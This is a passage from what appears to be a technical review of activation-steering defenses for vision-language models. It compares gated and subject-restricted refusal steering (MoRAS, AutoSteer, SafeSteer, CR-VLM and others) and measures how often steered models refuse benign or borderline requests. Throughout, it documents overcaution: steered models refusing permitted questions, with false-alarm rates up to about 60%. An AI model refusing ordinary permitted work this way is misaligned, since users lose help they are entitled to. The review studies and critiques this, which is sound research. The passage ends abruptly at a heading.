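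*PatchBench* proposes no competing method, and it tests the weak point of a null-space guarantee by using benign prompts close to those the steering is supposed to block. For each model, it starts from 50 harmful prompts that the model answered. A language model then writes ten benign variants of each prompt, five that keep its structure and five that reuse its alarming words in an innocent context, for a total of 500 per model. The paper tests AlphaSteer and three other steering methods on four text models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

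Across these methods, MMLU accuracy could stay almost unchanged while refusals of the benign neighbors rose sharply. This result covers the methods as a group, so it doesn't show that AlphaSteer's projection is the cause. But it is the pattern to expect if H contains mostly everyday requests, because activations for exam questions would lie near the benign span and hardly change, while those for an innocent question with the vocabulary of a harmful one would lie outside it. The same experimental design would work for NullSteer, with neighbors that share either the wording of a harmful request or the objects in its image.

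## Steering only when a request looks risky

NullSteer is designed to protect benign requests through the steering matrix itself. A more common approach is to add a gate that estimates how risky each request is. ASTRA's proportional rule does something similar for each token, without assessing the request as a whole. A gate makes it practical to use a very strong intervention, but a benign request is then steered at full strength whenever the gate wrongly classifies it as risky.

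### What false alarms cost

Three rates determine how often a gated model refuses benign requests:

over-refusal = f · R + (1 − f) · u

Here f is the gate's false-alarm rate, the share of benign requests it steers. The model refuses a share R of those steered requests and a share u of the benign requests that the gate leaves unsteered.

As an invented example, suppose the model refuses 90% of requests when steered and 1% otherwise. If the gate has a false-alarm rate of 2% on ordinary questions, over-refusal on them is 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 1%, or 2.8%. If its false-alarm rate on borderline-benign requests is 30%, over-refusal on those is 27.7%. A test where one benign request in twenty is borderline would hide this problem, because overall over-refusal would be only 4.0%. Keeping over-refusal on borderline requests down to 5% would require a false-alarm rate below 4.5% on those requests.

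The benefit of a gate therefore depends mostly on how often it wrongly flags borderline-benign requests. Studies rarely report this false-alarm rate, f, but readers can often work out a minimum. If a system leaves unflagged requests alone, every new refusal of a borderline-benign request must come from a false alarm, so f is at least as large as the rise in the refusal rate on those requests.

### Risk-adaptive Activation Steering

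*Risk-adaptive Activation Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models* (Park and Choi, 2025) argues that vision-language models pay too little attention to the dangerous part of an image. When a model is asked "How can I make the item in the image?", its activations are similar whether the image shows a chair or a bomb. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2025) developed risk-adaptive activation steering further and renamed it MoRAS. The details and results below are for MoRAS.

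The model first writes one sentence about anything in the image that matters for safety, including any text. It then receives the image and question again, together with that sentence and an instruction to refuse unsafe requests, and generates three tokens. MoRAS compares the probabilities behind those tokens with typical ones for 50 harmful text questions. The similarity S, a cosine, gives a risk score r between 0 and 1:

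r = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(S − S₀)))

S₀ is the average similarity over 100 calibration examples, so a request with that similarity gets a score of 0.5, and k sets how steeply the score rises. Finally, the model answers the original question without the added text, while MoRAS moves its activations toward μ, the average activation for the harmful questions:

h′ = h + r(μ − h) = (1 − r)h + rμ

At r = 1, the average replaces the activation completely. MoRAS does this only at the last layer and for the first three tokens of the answer. Since no layer comes afterwards, steering can affect the answer only by changing at least one of those three tokens. If it changes none of them, a model with deterministic decoding gives the same answer as it would without steering.

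If steering changes the opening, the model usually starts with "I'm" and then apologizes. Intermediate strengths can mix this opening with the unsteered one. When LLaVA-1.5 7B was asked whether a cat or a dog in a picture was larger, it began its answer with "It'm difficult" at a strength of 0.6 and refused at 0.8.

#### The same intervention with and without the gate

Park and colleagues also replaced the estimated risk score with a fixed value for every request. The table shows how often attacks on LLaVA-1.5 7B succeeded on SPA-VL, a set of harmful questions about images, and how the model scored on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test of school science.

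| Risk score | Attack success | MM-Vet | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 47.2% | 30.5 | 69.5 |
| 0.25 for every request | 38.1% | 30.1 | 68.6 |
| 0.5 for every request | 18.5% | 23.9 | 65.5 |
| 0.75 for every request | 0.8% | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| Estimated for each request | 7.6% | 30.5 | 69.5 |

This is strong evidence that the gate works on ordinary questions. At 0.75, the intervention makes the model useless, and a ScienceQA score far below chance suggests that the model refuses nearly everything. With the estimated scores, the same intervention does not lower the score on either test. The near-total refusal at 0.75 also means that R is close to 100% for a benign request with a high risk score, so only the gate protects such a request.

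#### Benign scores

The next table gives MM-Vet scores before and after adding MoRAS, along with the subscore for questions that require longer answers.

| Model | MM-Vet: unsteered / MoRAS | Generation: unsteered / MoRAS |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 30.5 / 30.5 | 21.8 / 21.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 35.6 / 35.1 | 21.6 / 23.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 52.8 / 50.8 | 44.9 / 39.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 48.7 / 46.9 | 41.1 / 36.9 |
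| InternLM-XComposer-2.5 | 50.1 / 49.8 | 43.4 / 42.5 |

On ScienceQA and GQA, a test of short questions about images, all five models scored the same as before. This fits the mechanism, because short answers rarely begin like a refusal. The losses on MM-Vet were small, with the largest equivalent to about four of the 218 questions. Only LLaVA-1.5 7B had no loss, but Park and colleagues used its MM-Vet scores to choose how much weight the risk score gives to later tokens.

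The drop in generation scores for LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen-VL-Chat may have a simple cause. The similarity S gives the three tokens weights of 1, 0.3 and 0.09, so it depends mostly on the first. Suppose the typical refusal begins with "I'm" and a benign answer begins with "I" followed by other words, with the model nearly certain of every token. Then

S = 1 / (1 + 0.3² + 0.09²) ≈ 0.91

For LLaVA-1.5 7B, S₀ = 0.712 and k = 15.955 give a risk score of 0.96. The score for LLaVA-OneVision is about 0.88. Real probabilities are more spread out than this calculation assumes, so the effect is probably weaker in practice. Still, a request for a first-person diary entry could look like a request for bomb instructions just because both responses start with "I". Reading the answers that lost marks would show whether this happens.

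#### Borderline requests

Park and colleagues measured over-refusal in LLaVA-1.5 7B with XSTest and the hard subset of OR-Bench. They also tested competing defenses, which makes this one of the more useful comparisons in the literature. In the table, attack success is the average of their results on five sets of attacks.

| Defense | Attack success | MM-Vet | XSTest refused | *OR-Bench* refused |
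|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 30.5 | 4.0% | 23.4% |
| Safety prompt | 29.6% | 29.5 | 46.0% | 72.6% |
| AutoSteer | 27.9% | 29.3 | 62.4% | 89.3% |
| ASTRA | 29.0% | 29.0 | 5.4% | 24.2% |
| MoRAS | 6.7% | 30.5 | 7.2% | 27.7% |

With MoRAS, the model refused 8 more of XSTest's 250 safe prompts than it did without steering, and its refusal rate on OR-Bench rose by 4.3 percentage points. Park and colleagues call the increase modest, which is fair given how much attack success fell.

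Neither test includes images, though, which MoRAS was designed for. Park and colleagues paired their question about making an item with pictures of 100 safe and 100 dangerous objects, but only to measure how well the model's activations and similarity scores separated the two groups. They don't report how many of the safe requests the steered model refused. The safe objects were also things like chairs and clothes, not toy guns or kitchen knives.

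The risk score may produce more false alarms on borderline images. It measures how close the model comes to refusing when given a safety prompt, and safety prompts increased refusals of benign *MOSSBench* requests in experiments by Shayegani and colleagues. The image description may help MoRAS distinguish a toy from a weapon, but only if the model describes the toy correctly.

### AutoSteer

*Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutoSteer, which uses a separate probe to decide when to steer. The probe is a small classifier that estimates from the model's activations how likely the output is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, AutoSteer uses a trained matrix to steer the model toward refusal. Otherwise the model answers normally. AutoSteer also selects the probe's layer automatically by scoring how well each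 layer distinguishes safe inputs from unsafe ones.

The paper reports that AutoSteer maintains general abilities, and its loss of only 1.2 points on MM-Vet (see the table above) seems to support this. But AutoSteer also raised refusals of safe prompts from 4.0% to 62.4% on XSTest and from 23.4% to 89.3% on OR-Bench. Its gate must therefore have opened by mistake on at least 58% of XSTest prompts and 66% of OR-Bench prompts. It can't have opened on many MM-Vet questions, or that score would have fallen much further. The invented example at the start of this section shows the same pattern with smaller numbers.

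Park and colleagues had a competing method to promote and trained the probe for LLaVA-1.5 7B themselves, so part of the result could reflect a poor setup, although they used the original threshold of 0.5. On LLaVA-OneVision, where they ran the original implementation unchanged, AutoSteer lowered the MM-Vet score from 52.8 to 47.5, a much larger loss than on LLaVA-1.5 7B. The losses on Qwen-VL-Chat and InternLM-XComposer-2.5 were 4.9 and 3.4 points. Park and colleagues didn't test AutoSteer on borderline-benign images either.

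A probe can easily fail this way if the harmful and benign examples in its training data differ in obvious respects, such as vocabulary. It can then separate them without learning the difference between asking how to kill a person and asking how to kill a Python process. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which proposes a selective steering method for text-only models, similarly lists triggers that are unstable across domains as a main limitation of earlier work.

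### SafeSteer

Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSteer*, also train a classifier on activations, but they don't leave benign requests alone. (A different defense with the same name, by Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, works at the decoding stage.)

For each request, SafeSteer computes a steering vector by subtracting the model's activation for the plain request from its activation for the same request with a safety prefix. Because this difference includes a lot besides caution, Zeng and colleagues collected such differences for many malicious and benign inputs and found the five directions along which they varied most. SafeSteer amplifies the part of the vector that lies in this five-dimensional "safety subspace" and shrinks the rest.

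The classifier's estimate p, the probability that the request is malicious, then sets the steering strength:

α = α₀(2p − 1)

h′ = h + α · |h| · v/|v|

With α₀ = 1, the setting for LLaVA-1.5, SafeSteer pushes the activation toward caution by 0.96 times its own length when p = 0.98, and away from caution by the same amount when p = 0.02. It applies no push when p = 0.5. SafeSteer therefore steers an obviously benign request about as strongly as an obviously malicious one for the first 30 tokens of the answer. It also adds the safety prefix to the response when p is above 0.5.

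Zeng and colleagues tested SafeSteer on benign requests using MM-Vet. LLaVA-1.5 7B's score rose from 28.1 to 29.8, while MiniGPT-4's fell from 23.3 to 23.0 and Qwen2.5-VL's from 52.6 to 52.5. The abstract's claim that SafeSteer improves accuracy on normal tasks by 1–2% is therefore true for only one of the three models. They also used MM-Vet scores to choose the layer, the number of dimensions, the strength and the number of steered tokens for LLaVA-1.5, so its gain of 1.7 points, or about four questions, could easily come from that selection.

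The scores show little damage on ordinary questions, which is surprising for steering this strong. An experiment that added the components one at a time shows that the classifier is mostly responsible. When LLaVA-1.5 received the safety prefix on every input, attack success fell from 62.8% to 21.2%, but the MM-Vet score fell from 28.1 to 9.2. With the classifier deciding when to apply the prefix, attack success stayed at 21.2% and MM-Vet recovered to 27.8. The classifier prevented about 98% of the loss in MM-Vet score, so it can't have flagged more than a few MM-Vet questions.

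Zeng and colleagues also tested the classifier directly. Its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random malicious input a higher score than a random benign one, was above 0.99 for all three models. But the benign inputs were again MM-Vet questions, and the malicious ones were jailbreak attempts, many with distinctive images, such as typed instructions or adversarial noise. A classifier could do well by recognizing what an attack looks like, without detecting whether a request is harmful. The test also didn't include borderline-benign images, such as a photograph of a toy gun, so it doesn't show how the classifier would score them.

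Such images are especially worth testing with SafeSteer because it steers in both directions. If the classifier correctly labels a borderline request as benign, steering away from refusal might prevent a refusal the unsteered model would have given. If it misclassifies a harmful request as benign, the same steering makes the model less cautious than it was without any defense.

### Adapting the intervention without a gate

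SPO-VLM adds the same vector to every request, whether or not it looks risky, although the paper calls the steering adaptive. Wu and colleagues were promoting this method when they reported ASTRA's large losses. They combine vectors from three text datasets into one, then refine it with reinforcement learning that rewards low toxicity and agreement with the image. The model's weights stay fixed.

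The abstract promises strong benign performance "without compromising visual understanding capabilities". The results vary much more than that:

| Model | MM-Vet: unsteered / SPO-VLM | SQA: unsteered / SPO-VLM | MME: unsteered / SPO-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 32.58 / 31.11 | 68.10 / 66.20 | 1742 / 1370 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 49.13 / 49.80 | 79.13 / 81.82 | 1630 / 1753 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 28.60 / 20.19 | 74.38 / 60.37 | 1560 / 1489 |

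SPO-VLM improved Qwen2-VL slightly but made LLaVA-1.5 less helpful, lowering its MM-Vet score by 29% and its score on SQA, a question-answering test, by 14 points.

Park and colleagues' results are another reason to doubt the paper's figures for ASTRA. When they ran the original ASTRA code on LLaVA-1.5 13B, the model's MM-Vet score fell only from 35.6 to 34.8.

It's also unclear whether the steering or the preference optimization produced the benign results. The experiment comparing the initial vector with the refined one covers only Qwen2-VL and only safety scores. Refinement reduced toxicity from 20.97% to 11.54%, but its effect on the benign scores is unknown. The printed formula for the visual reward is the *negative* of the cosine similarity between image and caption activations, so maximizing it would make the two less similar. This may be a typo, since the stated aim is the opposite.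 The benign tests were all capability benchmarks, with no measure of over-refusal and no borderline-benign images.

*DACO* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, CVPR 2026) adapts to the content of the activation instead. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a large learned set. Some of these directions were labeled desirable or undesirable with the help of a dictionary of about 15,000 concepts. During inference, DACO removes whatever amount of the undesirable directions it finds in an activation, so the size of the undesirable component acts as the risk signal. It also adds a fixed amount of each desirable direction for every request.

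The table compares MMMU accuracy under DACO with plain activation addition and with a safety prompt.

| Model | Unsteered | Plain addition | Safety prompt | DACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 54.6% | 44.1% | 51.6% | 52.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 34.6% | 29.2% | 32.8% | 33.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 66.3% | 53.2% | 62.9% | 62.0% |

DACO reduced accuracy far less than plain addition did and scored higher on all the safety tests. Qwen2.5-VL's fluency score fell from 0.917 to 0.905 with DACO and to 0.691 with plain addition. But InternVL3.5 lost 4.3 points with DACO, slightly more than with the safety prompt, so "maintaining general-purpose capabilities" somewhat overstates the result for that model.

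The main results don't cover refusals of borderline-benign images, but omissions may be a more worrying side effect than refusals. The dictionary includes concepts such as "weapon" and "bomb". If DACO treats them as undesirable and removes them from the activations for a photograph of a sword in a museum, the model might answer without identifying the object as a sword. Counting refusals wouldn't detect that error, and neither would MMMU unless its questions happened to involve such objects.

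## Refusing by subject: CR-VLM

A gate can also sort requests by subject rather than risk. A school might want its biology tutor to answer questions about cells and refuse questions about poetry, although neither is harmful. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering to Say No*, built CR-VLM, which steers a vision-language model to answer questions in an allowed subject and refuse all others. So over-refusal here means refusing an allowed question.

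CR-VLM's central result is that protecting the allowed questions keeps steering from making the model refuse nearly all of them. Without that protection, steering raised refusals from 0 to 95.0% on disallowed questions and from 0 to 97.0% on allowed ones. With it, the model still refused 95.0% of the disallowed questions but only 0.5% of the allowed ones.

### A refusal vector from a supplied phrase

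Building a refusal vector normally requires examples of the model refusing, but the models in this study rarely refuse, even when told to. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that explains how to trade bitcoin although its system prompt forbids the topic. The difference between its activations with and without that prompt would mostly reflect the prompt's wording.

Yang and colleagues therefore supply the refusal themselves. They append a fixed phrase, such as "Sorry,", to each disallowed question and record the activations as the model processes it. The vector is

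s = (mean activation on disallowed questions followed by the phrase) − (mean activation on the same questions alone)

Both averages use the same questions, so most of the subject matter cancels out. The remaining difference combines the effect of having started to refuse with the effect of ending on the word "Sorry" and a comma. The vector therefore contains very little information about which subjects to refuse, so something else has to make the refusals selective. On LLaVA-1.5 7B, the vector produced more refusals of disallowed questions than one taken from system prompts.

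### The small model and its losses

That job falls to a small network, which reads each activation h and predicts a steered one:

h′ = h + a · p · Δ(h)

Here Δ(h) is an update computed by three layers, p is a gate between 0 and 1, and a is a learned scale. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the three layers have about 9.4 million weights, which Yang and colleagues train on 400 questions. They steer that model at layers 12 to 32. Training minimizes the sum of four losses:

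- The refusal loss pulls the activations of disallowed questions toward h + λs, in both direction and length, where λ is the steering strength.
- The protection loss covers allowed questions. A reconstruction term penalizes any difference between h′ and h, and two gate terms push p toward 0.
- The orthogonality loss is the squared cosine between the average update for disallowed questions and the average update for allowed ones. It is smallest when the two are at right angles.
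- The vision loss uses images without question text. It compares a disallowed image followed by the refusal phrase with an allowed image, and trains the network's own shift between the two groups to point the same way.

Training can easily reduce the gate penalty without weakening the steering, because only the product a · p · Δ(h) affects the model. If p fell from 1 to 0.01 on every question while Δ grew a hundredfold, the penalty on p would almost vanish and the steering would be unchanged. This rescaling would not reduce the reconstruction term, which is computed from the final activation.

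The orthogonality loss allows a large update to the activations for an allowed question, as long as the update is at right angles to the refusal update. The loss therefore protects against refusals better than against wrong answers.

### Refusals with and without the orthogonality loss

The experiments use MMMU and ScienceQA. Lu, Mishra and colleagues collected the ScienceQA questions from natural science, social science and language lessons (*Learn to Explain*, 2022). Yang and colleagues allowed one subject at a time and tested 200 allowed and 200 disallowed questions. Their four models, LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B, Idefics3 8B and InstructBLIP 7B, date from 2023 and 2024.

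The table shows what happened in LLaVA-1.5 7B when they removed only the orthogonality loss.

| Allowed subject | Disallowed refused: without / with the loss | Allowed refused: without / with the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Biology (ScienceQA) | 95.0% / 95.0% | 97.0% / 0.0% |
| Physics (ScienceQA) | 98.0% / 99.5% | 89.5% / 0.0% |
| Geography (ScienceQA) | 93.0% / 93.0% | 100% / 0.0% |
| Math (MMMU) | 98.5% / 97.0% | 80.5% / 9.5% |
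| Art theory (MMMU) | 97.0% / 97.5% | 91.0% / 1.5% |
| Geography (MMMU) | 97.5% / 93.0% | 96.0% / 4.0% |

The biology row matches the paper's headline figures except for one question in 200 (0.0% here, 0.5% elsewhere in the paper). Yang and colleagues present the headline comparison as a test of their whole protection mechanism, but given the matching numbers, it appears to be this experiment, which removed only one of the losses. If so, no published result shows what the gate or the reconstruction term contributes.

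Those two terms did surprisingly little by themselves, given that they directly penalize changes to allowed questions. The loophole in the gate penalty may be part of the reason. Another possible reason is that the reconstruction error is averaged over thousands of dimensions, so it can be tiny compared with a cosine even when the shift is large enough to cause a refusal.

Still, the effect is far too large to be due to chance and appears in all six subjects. This is good evidence that a trained steering module can separate two groups of questions that a single vector would push in the same direction.

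On ScienceQA, the easier dataset, human raters found at most 0.5% over-refusal in any of the four models. But on MMMU, the rate was 6.0 to 10.5% for math and 4.0 to 6.0% for geography. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rate for math was as high as 12.5%.

The models may have refused some of these questions without steering, and the paper gives no unsteered rates for MMMU. But steering probably caused most of LLaVA-1.5 7B's refusals of allowed math questions, since it refused 9.5% of them under CR-VLM and only 2.0% after fine-tuning. The false-alarm calculation in the previous section implies that CR-VLM wrongly treated about 8 to 10% of the allowed math questions as disallowed, plausibly because math closely resembles physics, engineering and finance, which MMMU also covers.

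ScienceQA may be easy partly because its questions often repeat the same wording. Lu and colleagues count 21,208 questions but only 9,122 distinct wordings, since the same wording recurs with new images or options. A random split can therefore put the same wording in both the training and test sets.

### Prompts, fine-tuning and persona vectors

Yang and colleagues compared CR-VLM with a system prompt that states the rule, a fine-tuned adapter (a small set of trained weights added to the model), and persona vectors. They derived the persona vectors from how a refusal-oriented system prompt changes the activations. The table gives human-rated refusals for LLaVA-1.5 7B, with disallowed questions first in each pair.

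| Method | Biology: disallowed / allowed | Math: disallowed / allowed | Art theory: disallowed / allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.0% / 0.0% | 18.0% / 35.0% | 28.5% / 4.5% |
| Persona vectors | 0.0% / 0.0% | 31.0% / 34.5% | 33.5% / 27.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 54.0% / 0.0% | 23.5% / 2.0% | 92.0% / 0.0% |
| CR-VLM | 95.0% / 0.5% | 97.0% / 9.5% | 97.5% / 1.5% |

With the system prompt or the persona vectors, the model refused *more* of the allowed math questions than of the disallowed ones. Persona vectors were unlikely to work here, because they come from a prompt that has little effect on these models, and they have no gate.

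The prompt's failure reflects the limits of the models more than the limits of prompting. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave text chatbots a similar task using only a system prompt. GPT-5 refused 98.4% of plainly off-topic questions and accepted 99.0% of the allowed ones. The open model Qwen-3 235B did about as well on both. Those tests had no images, but the results make it doubtful that a current vision-language model would need steering to keep to biology.

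Fine-tuning is the stronger baseline. CR-VLM refused more disallowed questions than fine-tuning in 41 of 48 comparisons. These comparisons cover only 24 combinations of model and subject, each labeled once by people and once by the LLM judge. Fine-tuning refused more in the other seven, all on InstructBLIP, but human raters found that the fine-tuned InstructBLIP also refused 24.0 to 46.5% of the allowed MMMU questions.

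Across models and subjects, the fine-tuned models refused between 7.5% and 100% of the disallowed questions. Variation that large suggests poorly chosen training settings as much as a limit of the method. CR-VLM also needs training for every new rule, so it shares the main drawback that Yang and colleagues see in fine-tuning.

#### The combined score

To put both refusal rates into one number, Yang and colleagues use the MB-Score:

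MB-Score = 2 · R · A / (R + A)

The score is the harmonic mean of R, the share of disallowed questions refused, and A, the share of allowed questions not refused, so it is low whenever either is low. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure to check that a model avoids harming people without becoming too cautious about damage to furniture. In the headline result, the score is 97.2% with the protection and 5.8% without it, although R is the same in both cases.

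Yang and colleagues report that CR-VLM consistently had the highest score. But calculating the score from their refusal rates gives one exception, ScienceQA geography, where fine-tuned InstructBLIP scores 99.0% and CR-VLM 96.9%. The score also treats wrongly answering and wrongly refusing as interchangeable, though they would affect a student using the biology tutor differently. A model that refuses 90% of disallowed questions and no allowed ones scores 94.7%, as does one that refuses every disallowed question and 10% of the allowed ones.

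### Accuracy on allowed questions

Yang and colleagues don't report whether the answers to allowed questions stayed correct. Their LLM judge checks only whether a response expresses a refusal, so a wrong or garbled answer to an allowed question counts as a success. If steering lowered accuracy in biology from 70% to 50%, the over-refusal rate could still be 0.5% and the MB-Score 97.2%.

The damage may be smaller than that, because the reconstruction term penalizes changes to the activations for allowed questions, and plots at layer 25 show those activations staying close to where they started. But two-dimensional plots can hide a shift, as with NullSteer, and CR-VLM can intervene at 21 layers of LLaVA-1.5 7B, so small errors could add up.

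ScienceQA includes the correct option for every question, so closing this gap would take little work. Scoring the existing responses and the unsteered model's would give a paired comparison on 200 questions per subject. Without that comparison, the evidence supports the claim that CR-VLM keeps *answering* allowed school questions, but not that it preserves helpfulness on them.

### From school subjects to risky requests

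The subject of a text is among the easiest things to read from a language model's activations, so a gate that only has to tell biology from grammar has an easy task. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) reports that a flat boundary could fully separate most pairs of six scientific topics, with computer science and electrical engineering as the usual exception. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) found that questions from 14 high school subjects formed separate clusters.

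In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) developed a text-only forerunner of CR-VLM. Their method adds a refusal vector when an activation is similar enough to a stored "condition" vector. They also reversed the rule, so that a model answered one category and refused everything else. This restriction worked better for categories whose meaning was further from the others; for example, hate speech was easier to isolate than legal opinions.

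Harmful and borderline-benign requests often share a subject, as the shop owner's question about shoplifting does with a thief's. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found that a text model's activations separated ordinary benign requests from malicious ones, while those for wrongly refused requests overlapped with the malicious ones. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models were also more likely to refuse benign requests whose activations lay closer to patterns they had learned to refuse. (*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, mentioned earlier, instead placed wrongly refused requests among the answered ones, so the geometry isn't settled.)

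Lei and colleagues measured something close to this problem by rewriting off-topic questions to look as if they belonged to the chatbot's job. The rewriting lowered GPT-5's refusal rate from 98.4% to 63.4% and Qwen-3 235B's from 99.3% to 28.7%. They also tried plain activation steering on three smaller models, each in two chatbot roles. The refusal rate for disguised questions rose in all six cases but stayed below 50% in four. In two cases the steered model also accepted fewer allowed questions, and the larger drop was from 77.1% to 64.7%. Judging from the percentages, each case had only about 35 allowed questions, so that drop is roughly four or five questions. They didn't test CR-VLM, whose trained gate might do better, but their results are a reason not to assume the biology result is typical.

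A harder test would use harmful and benign requests about the same subject. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs of text prompts that name the same event or institution, where the benign one asks for an explanation and the harmful one asks the model to argue for something. CR-VLM could be trained and tested on similar pairs with images added. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only rules about subjects, for lack of suitable benchmarks, and call the extension to explicit policies straightforward. Their opening example suggests it isn't, because whether the model should discuss bitcoin trading in that example depends on whether trading is legal for the user, which can't be determined from the subject of the question.

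The role of the image is also mostly untested. The wording of a school question usually reveals its subject, so CR-VLM could score well on these datasets without using the picture. When Yang and colleagues blanked out the text, removing the vision loss made the model less likely to start with a refusal word. This shows that the loss changes how the model responds to images, but a general tendency to refuse would produce the same result. With text and image together, the loss raised the cosine between the predicted activations and an image-only reference by 0.01 to 0.06, to at most 0.25. A better test would ask the same question about every picture, such as "What is this used for?", so that only the picture determines whether the model may answer.

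## Steering refusal when the image cannot answer the question

CR-VLM steers a model to refuse questions outside its subject. A vision-language model may also need to decline a question because the image doesn't contain the answer. If a user shares a photograph of three dogs in ceremonial clothes and asks what event they are attending, a confident answer would be a guess, and a refusal can be more helpful. In this setting, over-refusal means declining a question that can be answered from the image.

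*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) used steering to make models refuse more often when the image cannot answer the question. Refusals rose a little in almost every test, and the steered models never refused to describe an image. The paper accurately reports no sign of indiscriminate refusal, but its tests don't rule out that steering also increases refusals of ordinary questions that the image can answer.

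### The unanswerable questions

The questions come from a benchmark by Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MoHoBench*, which has 12,158 questions about 2,334 images. AI models wrote the questions, which are of four types:

- Context-dependent questions need information from outside the image, such as why elephants have gathered by the water.
- False-premise questions assume something the image contradicts, such as a blizzard in a scene without snow.
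- Subjective or philosophical questions ask for a judgment, such as whether a lone giraffe prompts reflection on belonging.
- Vague questions don't make clear what they refer to, such as a question about "the thing".

To make the benchmark difficult, Zhu, Duan and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer. This filter also favors questions that can in fact be answered, since strong models would try to answer those too. One of the five models, o1, then checked that each question fitted its type, and the researchers rated a sample of 100 on whether they were unanswerable and fitted their type. The average score was 2.63 out of 3, so some questions are probably debatable.

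One published example asks for the purpose of "the item on the table". The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified the item as a vintage phone and explained what phones are for. After fine-tuning, the model responded that the question was too vague to answer. Another trained version mentioned a phone and a lamp, so the most helpful response would probably have covered both. The benchmark counts the refusal as correct and the explanation as a failure.

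Refusal is hardest to justify for subjective questions. Most people who ask what a picture evokes want an interpretation, which a refusal doesn't give them. These questions make up about a third of MoHoBench, so a higher refusal rate on the benchmark doesn't always make a model more helpful.

### Four labels and a flag

A plain refusal count can't show whether a model noticed that evidence was missing. Suresh and colleagues therefore had an LLM judge, Qwen3.5, give each response one of four labels:

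- An attempted answer commits to an answer, even if it hedges or includes some refusal language.
- An evidence-based refusal declines because the image can't support an answer, for example because the question is ambiguous or has a false premise.
- A safety-based refusal declines because the request is supposedly harmful or disallowed.
- A generic refusal gives neither reason.

A separate flag marks mixed responses, which contain both refusal language and a real attempt to answer, such as "I can't tell what the event is, but it's a royal wedding." The flag is independent of the label, so a mixed response can be labeled as either an answer or a refusal.

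The labels record the reason given in a response, which may not be what caused the refusal. Mixed responses also aren't always bad. One that declines to name the dogs' event but suggests a costume party or a photo shoot could be more useful than a plain refusal, like the safe completions in *DUAL-Bench*.

The study reports no human check of the judge's labels. In the original benchmark, people agreed with a different judge's labels 91.4% of the time. A similar error rate here would be larger than many of the steering effects, although errors that affected steered and unsteered responses equally would mostly cancel out.

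### How the vector was built and tested

Suresh and colleagues ran 5,000 unanswerable questions through each of three models (InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B) and sorted the questions by whether the model refused or answered. The steering vector is the difference between the mean activations for refused and answered questions at the last input token. The researchers balanced the two groups by question type so that the vector wouldn't mainly capture the difference between, for example, philosophical and false-premise questions.

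They then applied the plain update to the last input token and to each generated token, without a gate. They used 250 separate questions to choose the layer and strength, and the test images didn't appear in any earlier step. A sound test needs this separation of data, and few of the other studies document it as clearly.

The test set has 900 questions about 176 images. Each model answered them under seven conditions, one with no added instruction and six with one of three instructions placed either before or after the question. The three instructions were to refuse if the image lacked evidence, to refuse harmful requests, and to refuse anything the model shouldn't answer. Three models and seven conditions give 21 comparisons of steered and unsteered responses. The confidence intervals account for several questions sharing an image.

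Each model had two controls. One was a random vector. The other was computed with the same formula as the real vector, but with the "answered" and "refused" labels shuffled within each question type. Both were applied at the same strength and location as the real vector.

### A small but consistent increase in refusals

Steering raised the refusal rate in all 21 comparisons, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points. The confidence interval excludes zero in every comparison except InternVL3-8B with the safety instruction before the question. The table shows how many of the 900 questions had a different outcome under steering without an added instruction.

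| Model | Newly refused | Of those, evidence-based | Newly answered | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 90 | 61 | 18 | +8.0 points |
| InternVL3-8B | 60 | 32 | 20 | +4.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85 | 54 | 38 | +5.2 points |

Steering changed the outcome for 123 questions in Qwen2.5-VL. The model refused 85 that it used to answer and answered 38 that it used to refuse, a net gain of 47 refusals. If the vector worked only by making the model more sensitive to missing evidence, it shouldn't have led to those 38 answers. Some of these changes may be noise, and the random vectors also changed outcomes in both directions.

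The controls show that the steering vector's direction matters. Suresh and colleagues ran them in two of the seven conditions, with no added instruction and with the evidence instruction before the question. Neither control clearly raised refusals in any model, and the real vector produced refusal rates 4.9 to 11.9 points higher than the controls did. However, each model had only one random vector, and random vectors can differ in their effects. InternVL3-8B's random vector lowered refusals by about 2 points, which slightly inflates the gap between it and the real vector.

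The stated reasons for refusing were less consistent. Across the 21 comparisons, between 42.6% and 81.6% of the new refusals cited missing evidence, and most of the rest were generic. Safety-based refusals were very rare and appeared only with the safety instruction. This is consistent with building the vector from harmless questions, whereas MARS builds its vector from refusals of harmful text.

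#### Which questions the models newly refused

The largest increase, 15.1 points, was in InternVL3-2B with the evidence instruction after the question. The model refused 136 more questions, 55 of which were subjective. In the same condition, 43 of Qwen2.5-VL's 70 additional refusals were on subjective questions. If users generally want answers to those questions, much of the measured gain is over-refusal. Without an instruction, only 5 to 8 of each model's additional refusals were on subjective questions, so the smaller gain in that condition is a better measure of the benefit.

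### Compared with post-training and instructions

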